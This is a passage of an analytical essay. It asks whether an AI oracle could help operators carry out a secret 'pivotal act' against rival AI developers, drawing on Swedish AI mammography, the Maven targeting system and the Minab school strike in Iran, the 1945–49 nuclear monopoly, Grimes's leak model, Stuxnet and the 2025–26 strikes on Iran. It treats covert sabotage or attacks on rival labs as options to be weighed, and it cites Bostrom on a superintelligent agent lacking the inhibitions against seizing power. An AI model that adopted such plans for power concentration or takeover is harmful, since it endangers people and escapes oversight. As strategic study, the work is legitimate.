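The best evidence that machine advice can improve real decisions comes from breast screening in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The software scored each scan's risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

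Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, and they occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Given the size of the two groups, these rates correspond to roughly 340 cancers caught at screening with AI support and 260 without. Both groups had the same rate of false alarms, and radiologists had fewer scans to read with AI support.

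The fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant. This matters because some cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm, so more detections don't by themselves prove that women benefited. But interval cancers did not rise, and the radiologists found more cancers with less work.

Several features of the task probably explain why the advice survived here. The software worked from the same image as the radiologist, so nobody had to describe the case to it. Its advice was a mark on that image, and a radiologist who has read thousands of scans can look at the marked spot and judge it for herself. Researchers could also learn who had been right, because most missed cancers become apparent within two years.

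But the chest X-ray result suggests that a narrow task and a trained reader are not always enough. The Swedish programme also differed in that it acted on part of the advice automatically. The risk score determined how many radiologists would read a scan, without a doctor having to agree. The trial tested this rule together with the marks on the images, so it can't show how much of the gain came from each.

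Some parts of a plan against rival developers would resemble reading a mammogram. For example, an experienced analyst can judge a machine's opinion about whether a building in a satellite photograph is a data centre, because the question is narrow and has a definite answer. It would be harder to judge a machine's prediction about whether the rival will give up after losing the building, because no one has seen thousands of similar cases.

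### The Maven system in Iran

Choosing targets in a war looks at first like the narrow kind of task, because software marks places on images and trained people decide what to do about them.

The American military used the Maven Smart System in Iran. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project for sorting drone footage, and the data company Palantir later developed it into a much broader tool. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it works. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other intelligence into a single picture of the battlefield. Commanders can ask it for a list of targets of a certain type, such as missile batteries, in order of importance. It identifies the unit best placed to attack each target and proposes a route and a weapon. After the attack it can process the damage reports and produce a new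 list, all within minutes.

Since late 2024 the system had also included Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to the Air Force Times, Claude helped rank the targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

Maven was therefore doing much of what people would want from an oracle. It produced the plan, while people chose the aim and kept the formal right to approve. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that AI had reduced work that used to take hours or days to a matter of seconds. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer, writes in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that threat warnings used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach aircrews and now take two or three seconds.

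The speed of the attack depended on long preparation. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on *Washington Post* reporting, says that officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds more in the weeks before the war. The aircraft, missiles and crews were also in place. On the time condition, Maven shortened the time needed to check and carry out advice, but most of the preparation had already happened.

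Nor did fast strikes produce the result that the attackers wanted. The first day's attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nearly nine months later, as O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports, his son was leading the country, Iranian forces were still attacking American ones, and few oil tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. (The separate attacks on Iran's nuclear sites are a better test of how long bombing can hold back a technical programme.)

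This bears on the two ways of questioning an oracle that Ngo described. Commanders asked Maven which targets to hit and how, and it answered. People had to judge whether hitting those targets would end the war. Operators who chose bombing themselves and asked an oracle only for the targets could make the same mistake. Asking the open question of how to keep anyone from building a dangerous agent would at least let the oracle recommend something else.

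### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. Other counts go as high as 175. The school was next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military, and its building had once belonged to the base.

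Early reports mostly blamed people. According to a preliminary military assessment summarised by Klare, American intelligence maps did not show that the building had long since become a school. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that the base in Minab was fixed and already known to the military. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The people preparing the strike missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's computer systems did not share information.

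Later reports gave Maven a larger role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources took part in the Pentagon's internal review. The sources said military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. Some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions that had reduced the specialists' role.

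Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The false record was a human mistake that predated Maven's role in the war. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven then repeated the mistake in a recommendation, and people who trusted the system did not look for it. Even if the software worked as intended, as Palantir says, and a person made the final decision, as Amodei says, that doesn't show that anyone checked whether the building was still a base. Checking would not have been hard. Semafor notes that a search of Iranian business listings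 turned up the school.

The failure resembles the one in the medical trial. Patients knew of symptoms that they didn't mention to the chatbot, and an American military analyst knew of changes that never reached the list of targets. In both cases the people and the machine together had the information they needed, but it was not available where the decision was made. A more intelligent system might have noticed that its records were old and asked for new ones, but it could not have known the contents of a note that nobody had given it.

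### Relying too much on the machine

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a research institute in London, fears that this bias could make approving targets a formality. People who rely on recommendations that are usually right will be slow to notice a wrong one, and slower still when they have a long list to review and little time.

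People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody questions, and that an AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

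Gommers and colleagues followed the women in the Swedish screening programme for up to two years, counted the cancers that both methods had missed and published the figures. The American military had evidence almost at once that the school had been hit, an official told the Associated Press (2026), but after more than 120 days it had released no final account. Operators who acted secretly against rival developers would find it even harder to learn from their mistakes, because a public inquiry would reveal the plan.

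Maven's accuracy is another reason to check its output. The Air Force Times cites figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. The system may have improved since then, and recognising objects is only one of its functions. But if people were still better than Maven at this, it was the kind of task where, according to Vaccaro and colleagues, a person adds the most. A person who has no time to check Maven's output can't add that value.

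### What the average time per target measures

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in one day works out to about 86 seconds each, or slightly less if there were more targets. Over the first 38 days, with 13,000 targets, the average is about four minutes and 12 seconds.

These figures describe how often a target was hit, not how long somebody spent reviewing each one. Many people work in parallel, so if 40 teams had shared the first day's targets equally, each team would have had nearly an hour per target. Officers had also examined many of the targets before the war, some of them years before. An average also doesn't show the large differences between targets, since one may have a thick file while another is a vehicle that someone noticed ten minutes ago.

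A better estimate of the average would be

*number of teams* × *hours each team worked* ÷ *number of targets*

and it would have to include the hours before the war. Nobody outside the military has the figures. Feldstein says that the time operators have to review the intelligence is exceedingly small, which may well be right, but the 86 seconds are not evidence for it.

The Minab case suggests that total review time is the wrong thing to measure. Analysts have only minutes to assess a moving missile launcher, but the base in Minab had been in American records for years. There was plenty of time to check it, but the mistake remained because nobody who used the old record looked at the site again.

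This limits one remedy for a short window, which is to check likely targets before there is a plan. Those checks can go out of date within months, because a rival developer might sell a data centre to a hospital or move its training runs to another country. The operators would need to recheck every target, at least briefly, just before acting. But a plan against AI developers would probably involve far fewer targets than an air war, so they could spend longer on each.

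### Discretion and speed

People who are free to ignore a machine's advice may reject good advice, but if they act on it quickly, they are less likely to catch its errors. This trade-off is less serious the better they can tell good advice from bad.

Suppose, in this invented example, that an oracle makes 100 recommendations, 90 good and 10 harmful. Operators who judge them well accept 80% of the good ones and 20% of the harmful ones, while operators who judge them badly accept 50% of the good ones and 40% of the harmful ones. The second group is about as bad at telling good recommendations from harmful ones as the participants in Bean's trial were at judging the chatbots' suggestions.

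| How the operators decide | Good recommendations carried out | Harmful recommendations carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 90 | 10 |
| Review well | 72 | 2 |
| Review badly | 45 | 4 |

Good reviewers prevent eight harmful actions but also 18 useful ones. Their review is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than about two and a quarter times as much harm as a useful one does good. Bad reviewers prevent six harmful actions and 45 useful ones, so their review is worthwhile only if the harm is more than seven and a half times the benefit. An attack on the wrong building could easily be that harmful, unlike an unnecessary trip to the doctor.

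Operators also waste more good advice when a plan has several steps that all have to happen. If they decide on each step separately and accept good steps 80% of the time, they will accept all the steps of a sound five-step plan 33% of the time. If they accept good steps half the time, the figure is 3%. Operators would therefore do better to examine a plan thoroughly once and then carry it out as a whole. But then they can't stop partway through when something looks wrong, unless they keep people in reserve whose only job is to notice problems.

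With more reviewers, people could check the advice carefully and still act quickly. In a war, a government can assign hundreds of analysts to the work. A secret operation can't do that safely, so it has to give up some speed, secrecy or careful checking. If the operators give up the checking, the machine may in effect be making the decisions.

The Swedish trial suggests a partial solution, which is to check most carefully where the risk is highest. Operators could approve routine recommendations quickly and send the rest to a second team. How well this works depends on the rule for sorting them. The base in Minab was a fixed site that the military had known about for years, so a rule that sent only new or unusual targets to the second team would probably have left it out.

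## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its government expected the Soviet Union to build them too. An oracle's owners would be in a similar position, with a large technical lead that they knew was temporary. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses why the United States didn't use its lead to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

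Bostrom puts the American lead over the Soviet Union at about 49 months, twice the longest window in Yudkowsky's estimate. He thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in that time, or could have gained one. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and Britain, France and China followed in 1952, 1960 and 1964. To meet the standard of a pivotal act, the United States would have had to stop all four. Two of them, Britain and France, were allies, and Britain had helped to build the first bomb.

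### International control or an ultimatum

In 1946 the American government proposed to give up its monopoly. Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency under the United Nations would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment. Stalin rejected the plan because the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

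The harsher proposal was to build as many bombs as possible and threaten to destroy the industry behind any new nuclear programme. According to Bostrom, prominent supporters of a first strike or the threat of one included the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped shape American nuclear strategy, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

Russell's views changed over time. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) quotes a September 1945 letter in which Russell said that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he wouldn't dream of advocating it. A month later he proposed a world confederation that could justly go to war with the Soviet Union if it refused to join. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 when Russell wanted to pressure the Soviet Union into accepting the Baruch Plan.

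Perkins distinguishes between calling for war outright and calling for war only if an ultimatum fails. He argues that Russell never called for war outright, and that until 1947 Russell publicly expected the Soviets to give in. In March 1948 Russell offered no opinion on whether they would. In a private letter that May, he wrote that he did not think they would yield without war (Russell, 1948, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*).

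*Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* (Blitz, 2002) also describes the policy as a threat meant to prevent war. That fairly describes Russell's aim, but anyone who issues an ultimatum and expects a refusal is in effect choosing war. The difference between threatening war and choosing it therefore depends on a prediction of the other side's reply, which a good oracle could supply. Blitz contrasts Russell with Albert Einstein, who wanted to invite the Soviets into a world government and set it up without them if they refused. Einstein's policy carried less risk of war, but it would not have stopped the Soviet bomb.

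Perkins cites secret Pentagon plans from 1946 to 1950, with names such as BROILER and TROJAN, that included surprise nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union. Military staffs prepare for many wars that their governments never intend to start, but these documents suggest that the lack of a plan did not hold the United States back from attacking.

### Too few bombs and too few targets

For most of the monopoly, the United States had very few weapons to back up a threat. The table below gives the official figures from the US Department of Energy (1993) and the higher ones from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The forecasts in the table come from the Office of Reports and Estimates at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), as reported in Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

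| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Weapons (Gartner) | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | none yet |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 1950 to 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | the same, five days before the test |

By either count, the arsenal became large only when the monopoly was nearly over. According to the official figures, the United States had 13 weapons in 1947, when the Soviet programme was less advanced and presumably easier to set back, and built 123 in 1949 alone.

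American bomber crews would also have needed to know where their targets were. Soviet nuclear plants lay deep inside the country, and the security police ran them. Western intelligence found some sites. For example, a German physicist who had travelled to the Soviet Union for a job interview described a uranium plant at Elektrostal, 40 miles east of Moscow. But Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, writes that the CIA remained unaware of most of the programme. An attack on the known sites would probably have left much of it intact.

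A general war might have ended the programme, but it would have been enormously destructive, and America's allies would have suffered much of the damage. In the letter of May 1948, Russell wrote that military strategists had told him neither air power nor atomic bombs could stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe as far as the Straits of Dover. He added that the first atomic bombs would have to fall on Western Europe, because Russia would be out of reach, and that the Soviets could destroy every large English town without atomic bombs. Russell still thought the war would be worthwhile, but allied governments might understandably have disagreed.

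The same strategists advised waiting. They told Russell that in a few years the West would be in a better position and Russia would still not have the bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than sixteen months after he wrote the letter.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

The strategists' advice matched the official forecasts of when the Soviets would build a bomb, which became less accurate as the analysts did more work. The CIA's first estimate, in October 1946, was between 1950 and 1953, and its later estimates moved towards 1953. British intelligence did somewhat better, with an estimate of January 1951. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never match the American achievement.

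On 3 September 1949, five days after the first Soviet atomic test, an American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of it. Burr notes that on 20 September, while other parts of the government were confirming the finding, a new CIA paper still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

Fay (2014) disputes the usual view that these estimates failed to predict the test, arguing that prediction is not their purpose. The estimates did come with many caveats. In the CIA memorandum reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the analysts admit they could not determine the project's exact status. But a government deciding how long it could safely wait would naturally have treated a "most probable date" as a prediction.

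Steury traces the mistake mainly to uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1% or 2% uranium. Together with Britain, the United States had also gained control of foreign supplies, and it restricted exports of equipment that the Soviets could use to process uranium. Analysts relied on prewar geological surveys and concluded that the Soviets did not have enough uranium. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains that Western intelligence had no direct evidence of.

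The CIA did have indirect evidence. In January 1947 a source reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced only three to five tons a year. The only use for so much pure calcium was to extract uranium metal from ore. Shipping papers later showed that some of it went to Elektrostal. The Soviets could have made up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month with it.

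The analysts saw that the calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium. But they decided that the Soviets could not be running such a project, because it would need more ore than the surveys showed. As with the school in Minab, they gave more weight to an old record than to newer information already in the files.

### How well the Manhattan Project kept its secret

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a good test of how well a large institution can keep a secret. Bostrom says it employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom constructed or operated its buildings. The total over the whole project was much higher because many workers left and were replaced. The Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* cites estimates of over 600,000.

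Most of these people didn't know what they were helping to make. Only the project's officials and top scientists did, according to the Nuclear Museum. Bill Wilcox, who worked at the Oak Ridge plant, recalled asking at his job interview what he would be working on and being told only that it was secret. Many workers found out when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

Secrecy also helped the project move quickly. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that secrecy let officials make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics. Groves could count on funding as long as he had the support of the White House. In relation to the time condition, secrecy shortened the authorisation stage by excluding people who might have objected.

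The Soviet Union learned a great deal about the bomb despite American security. Wellerstein (2015) writes in *Why spy?* that Groves's security officers listened to telephone calls and read letters but caught no spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. One of those spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, was arrested only after the Soviet test. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. According to a history of the test on the Lynceans site, the first Soviet bomb may have been very similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki.

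The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from the public and from most of its own workers, but not from the Soviet Union, its main future rival. Dividing up knowledge does least to prevent leaks by the people who need to know most of the secret, such as the physicists designing the bomb. An oracle's operators would have the same difficulty. They could hire builders and programmers without telling them the plan's purpose, but the experts who checked the plan would have to see it.

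### A model of leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a formula for how long a group can keep a secret. If *N* people know it and *t* is the time in years, the probability that at least one of them gives it away is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*φt*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

*p* is the chance that a given person leaks the secret in a given year, deliberately or by accident, and *φ* is the yearly leak rate for the whole group. *φ* already accounts for the number of people, *N*, so multiplying it by *N* would count them twice. When *pN* is small, *φ* is approximately *pN*.

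Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out:

- the PRISM internet surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (up to 30,000 people, six years);
- the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis (up to 6,700 people, 25 years);
- unsound forensic work at the FBI (up to 500 people, six years).

He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave values of *p* from about 4 in a million to 245 in a million, a sixtyfold difference. The formula gives the following results for a secret that has to last two years.

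| People who know | Chance of a leak, lowest *p* | Chance of a leak, highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 7.7% | 84% |

A small group looks fairly safe on either estimate, but the risk for the large group depends almost entirely on which scandal the value of *p* comes from. The limit on group size is just as uncertain. To keep the chance of a leak below 5% for five years, the group could include about 2,500 people at the lowest value of *p* but only 42 at the highest.

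Grimes published a correction about five weeks after the paper. His original equation worked only if the number of people stayed the same. When he applied it to a group whose members gradually died, the calculated probability that the secret had already come out began to fall after a while, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixes this by adding up the risk over time. The correction doesn't affect the table, which assumes a group of constant size.

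Another problem is that the formula never gives more than a 63% chance of a leak in the first year, even if a million careless people know the secret, because *φ* is a probability and can't exceed 1. If people leak independently, the chance for the large group at the highest *p* is over 99%, not 84%.

A more serious weakness is that Grimes had only three cases, all of them secrets that came out. Leaving out secrets that were kept may make *p* too high. Grimes raises this possibility, but he thinks the true value for most secrets is more likely to be well above his lowest estimate, because he made cautious assumptions elsewhere, such as counting entire staffs as if everyone had known, which makes *p* too low. Three cases are too few to show which error is larger. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the values "completely unsupportable".

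Grimes counts leaks that expose a secret to the world, and by that measure the Manhattan Project stayed secret until the government announced the bomb. For plans against a rival, the most important omission from this measure is espionage. A spy who passes a plan to a rival has good reason to keep the theft quiet, so the operators could believe that their secret was safe while the target was already preparing for the attack.

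### What better advice could have changed

An oracle could have helped most with forecasting the Soviet bomb. The reports from Bitterfeld were already in the CIA's files, so the analysts needed better reasoning more than new information. If they had told Truman in 1947 that a Soviet bomb might be two years away, he could have built weapons faster or put more effort into negotiations. But a better forecast might also have strengthened the case for attacking at once, since the argument for waiting depended on there being plenty of time.

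An oracle might also have designed bombs that used scarce uranium and plutonium more efficiently. It could have suggested where to look for hidden nuclear plants, but people would still have had to do the searching.

Good advice also has to reach someone with the authority to act on it, and that person has to believe it. Bostrom describes how the physicist Leó Szilárd got the American bomb project started by persuading a colleague to persuade Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Even after the project reached its full size, Roosevelt doubted it would work. A government-owned oracle would have an easier route to the president, but he might be just as sceptical.

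The Baruch Plan seems to have failed less because Stalin misunderstood it than because he objected to being outvoted. A redrafted plan could have restored his veto, but he could then have blocked any punishment for breaking the agreement. A rival AI developer might be easier to persuade than Stalin if it came to believe that its own AI agent could destroy it, because Stalin had no comparable reason to fear his own bomb.

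Even an offer that benefits both sides can fail if one side doubts it is sincere. Bostrom's example is the 1986 Reykjavík summit, where Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him, because the Americans would not even share their milking machines.

The threat of war had a similar weakness. A columnist in The Spectator (1947) argued that a monopoly of the bomb would keep the peace only if other countries were convinced that its owner would use it. They might doubt that a peaceful power would, because it would have scruples about starting a war. An oracle's advice on how to word an ultimatum could not make a government willing to carry it out.

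Many Americans would probably have refused to support such a war even with a reliable plan. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the abruptness of nuclear weapons* guesses that killing millions of people was politically unacceptable when nobody could call it self-defence. The commenter adds that whether a lead is decisive depends partly on the holder's values. On this view, the United States may have had enough power to stop the Soviet Union but not a decisive advantage, because it would not use that power.

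Bostrom gives several more reasons why human organisations hold back. They tend to avoid gambles in which they could lose everything, even when the average result would be good. They follow rules against certain acts whatever the consequences, and they are wary of irreversible steps that have no precedent. Conspirators also have to worry about one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power from the rest, 35 of those 60 can later do the same to the other 25. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent agent might have none of these inhibitions. An oracle's operators would still have all of them, which makes them less likely both to misuse a plan and to carry out a good one.

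How willing people are to act also depends on the losses they expect, which good advice could reduce. Bostrom thinks a first strike would be much more tempting if a country could safely disarm all the others at the press of a button, with no deaths and almost no damage. Shulman (2011) argues that if AI progress sped up enough, a leading state could secure a monopoly with far smaller losses than the United States would have suffered to keep its nuclear one. An oracle that found such a method would remove much of the reason for refusing to act.

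In 1947, the most useful advice would have been how to stop the Soviet programme without a general war. Nobody knew how to do that then, but governments have since tried to hold back nuclear programmes with sabotage and limited air strikes.

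## Sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme

The United States and Israel have attacked Iran's nuclear programme secretly with a computer worm and openly with bombs. They had excellent intelligence and a much weaker opponent. They also had reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, which counted Iran's equipment and uranium. Until June 2025, these reports made it unusually easy to compare a secret programme before and after an attack.

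### The Stuxnet worm

The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's plant at Natanz. Journalists have described it as a joint American and Israeli operation, though neither government has formally admitted responsibility. David Sanger of the *New York Times* traced the operation's origins to 2006, and World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* dates the worm's release to June 2009. Preparation therefore took about three years, longer than Yudkowsky's upper estimate of two years for the window. An oracle could probably have written the software much faster, but people would still have had to study the plant and find a way in.

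The best-known estimate of the damage is about 1,000 centrifuges. In *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, Morton puts the loss at nearly 1,000 of 9,000, or about 11%.

The worm also spread far beyond its target. *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War* (Farwell and Rohozinski, 2011) reports that it infected more than 60,000 computers and was discovered in June 2010. The attackers had kept it secret for about a year after releasing it. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, later admitted that a software attack had affected the centrifuges.

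Whether Stuxnet worked depends partly on its aim. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* concludes that it failed if the aim was to destroy every centrifuge at the plant, but may have succeeded for a while if the aim was to destroy a limited number and stay hidden. A pivotal act would have to meet the first standard.

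The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded in 2013 that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment for a time. The Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won’t Work. Here’s Why*, which quotes him, points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. The stock might have grown even faster without the worm, so this growth doesn't prove that Stuxnet had no effect.

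The effect could have been small. A plant that loses a ninth of its centrifuges for a whole year loses roughly a ninth of that year's output, or about six weeks' worth. The real loss may have been smaller, because Iran had idle machines, or larger, if engineers shut down healthy centrifuges while they looked for the fault.

Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, is more sceptical than Lindsay. She calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and considers the 2009 version of Stuxnet neither very effective nor well timed. She thinks the attack may even have helped Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she argues that it made Iran take more care to protect its plants, and that Iran could carry on quietly because other countries believed the programme had suffered a major setback.

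Her claim of a net benefit is hard to test, because nobody knows how Iran would have behaved without the attack. But an oracle's operators would face the same danger. If they believed they had gained two years when they had gained only six weeks, they might relax at the wrong time.

Lindsay also argues that cyber weapons are harder to make and easier to defend against than people generally assume, and that they may slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. An oracle could remove much of the technical difficulty, so that part of his argument may not apply to its operators. But they would still face the social uncertainties he mentions.

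### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States joined in and attacked nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan in about 25 minutes. As with the air war of 2026, the speed depended on long preparation. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that two officers had spent more than 15 years studying Fordow.

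*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating.

Estimates of how long the strikes delayed the programme varied widely. American officials said the strikes had set it back by about two years. In a leaked report, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a delay of a few months. Israeli intelligence believed that the sites were damaged but that the programme had survived. Iran first called the damage quite superficial, and later called it significant and serious.

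Each government had a reason to prefer its own version. The estimates may also partly measure different things, since a country that has lost its factories but kept its enriched uranium needs years to rebuild the whole programme but perhaps much less time to make one bomb. The shorter time matters more for a pivotal act, because a single dangerous AI system would defeat its purpose.

Iran would have returned to its earlier position around mid-2027 if the American officials were right, or could have done so before the end of 2025 if the leaked report was. Inspectors would normally settle this, but Iran has not let them into the bombed sites.

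### What the inspectors could no longer check

Before the attack, the IAEA had a good idea of how much uranium Iran had. Its last estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), was 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. That is enough for about ten bombs by the agency's standard, if Iran enriched it further. By September 2026 the agency could no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location.

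The agency also lost track of a fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started before they could. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe the plant is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan, which the attackers hit. The agency still doesn't know exactly where it is, what state it is in or whether it contains nuclear material.

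In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to Iran and visited many of the sites that the attacks had not affected. But Iran gave them no access to the bombed sites, and the war of 2026 ended visits to the others. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported that it had stopped all inspections inside Iran in February and had since carried out only one, at the Bushehr nuclear power station.

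Murphy reports that by November 2026, Bushehr was still the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said there was no technical reason to keep the inspectors out. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that this reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim of the attacks, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Press TV is Iranian state media, but the order of events supports part of his argument, because the bombing prevented the planned visit to Isfahan. The bombing doesn't explain why inspectors could not go there in the following seventeen months.

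The attackers may therefore have delayed Iran's programme but lost their best source of information about it. Similarly, a rival AI developer that had published its research, answered regulators' questions and let outsiders test its models would have good reason to stop doing so if the oracle's operators attacked it. If it stopped, the operators would have less to tell the oracle when they asked it what to do next.

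### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign ended. They evidently did not think the first campaign had solved the problem, however long it had delayed the nuclear programme.

This time nuclear sites were only some of the targets. On 2 March the IAEA (2026) had no sign that any nuclear facility had been hit, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear facilities were attacked later in the war. Because there are no inspectors at the damaged sites, there is no independent measure of how much further the attacks delayed the programme.

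In June the US and Iran signed a 60-day memorandum that called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a suspension of sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). It expired on 17 August with no permanent deal in sight, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026).

*Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that the nuclear programme remained unresolved while the fighting drained American military stocks and political support. In November, after his party did very badly in the midterm elections, President Trump said that diplomacy might avert another major round of fighting, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026). Iran still refused to send its enriched uranium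 abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

Nearly a year and a half after the first bombs fell, the attackers had destroyed most of the known factories but did not know where the uranium was. They needed Iran's permission to verify that it was not using the uranium.

### Iraq after Osirak

Earlier, in June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating, and Iraq never rebuilt it.

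The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer re-examined the raid in 2011, using Iraqi sources that were not available to earlier writers. She found that it forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route to the bomb, but also led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed before. The programme was very inefficient, but after ten years Iraq was almost able to build a nuclear weapon. The programme ended only with the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed.

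Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Both sides may be right, since an attack can add to the work left and also lead the government to put more effort into it. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme has ten years of work left at its present pace and an attack adds five more. The programme would then take seven and a half years if the government doubled its effort, and five if it tripled it. In this example, the attack gains time only if the government increases its effort by less than 50%.

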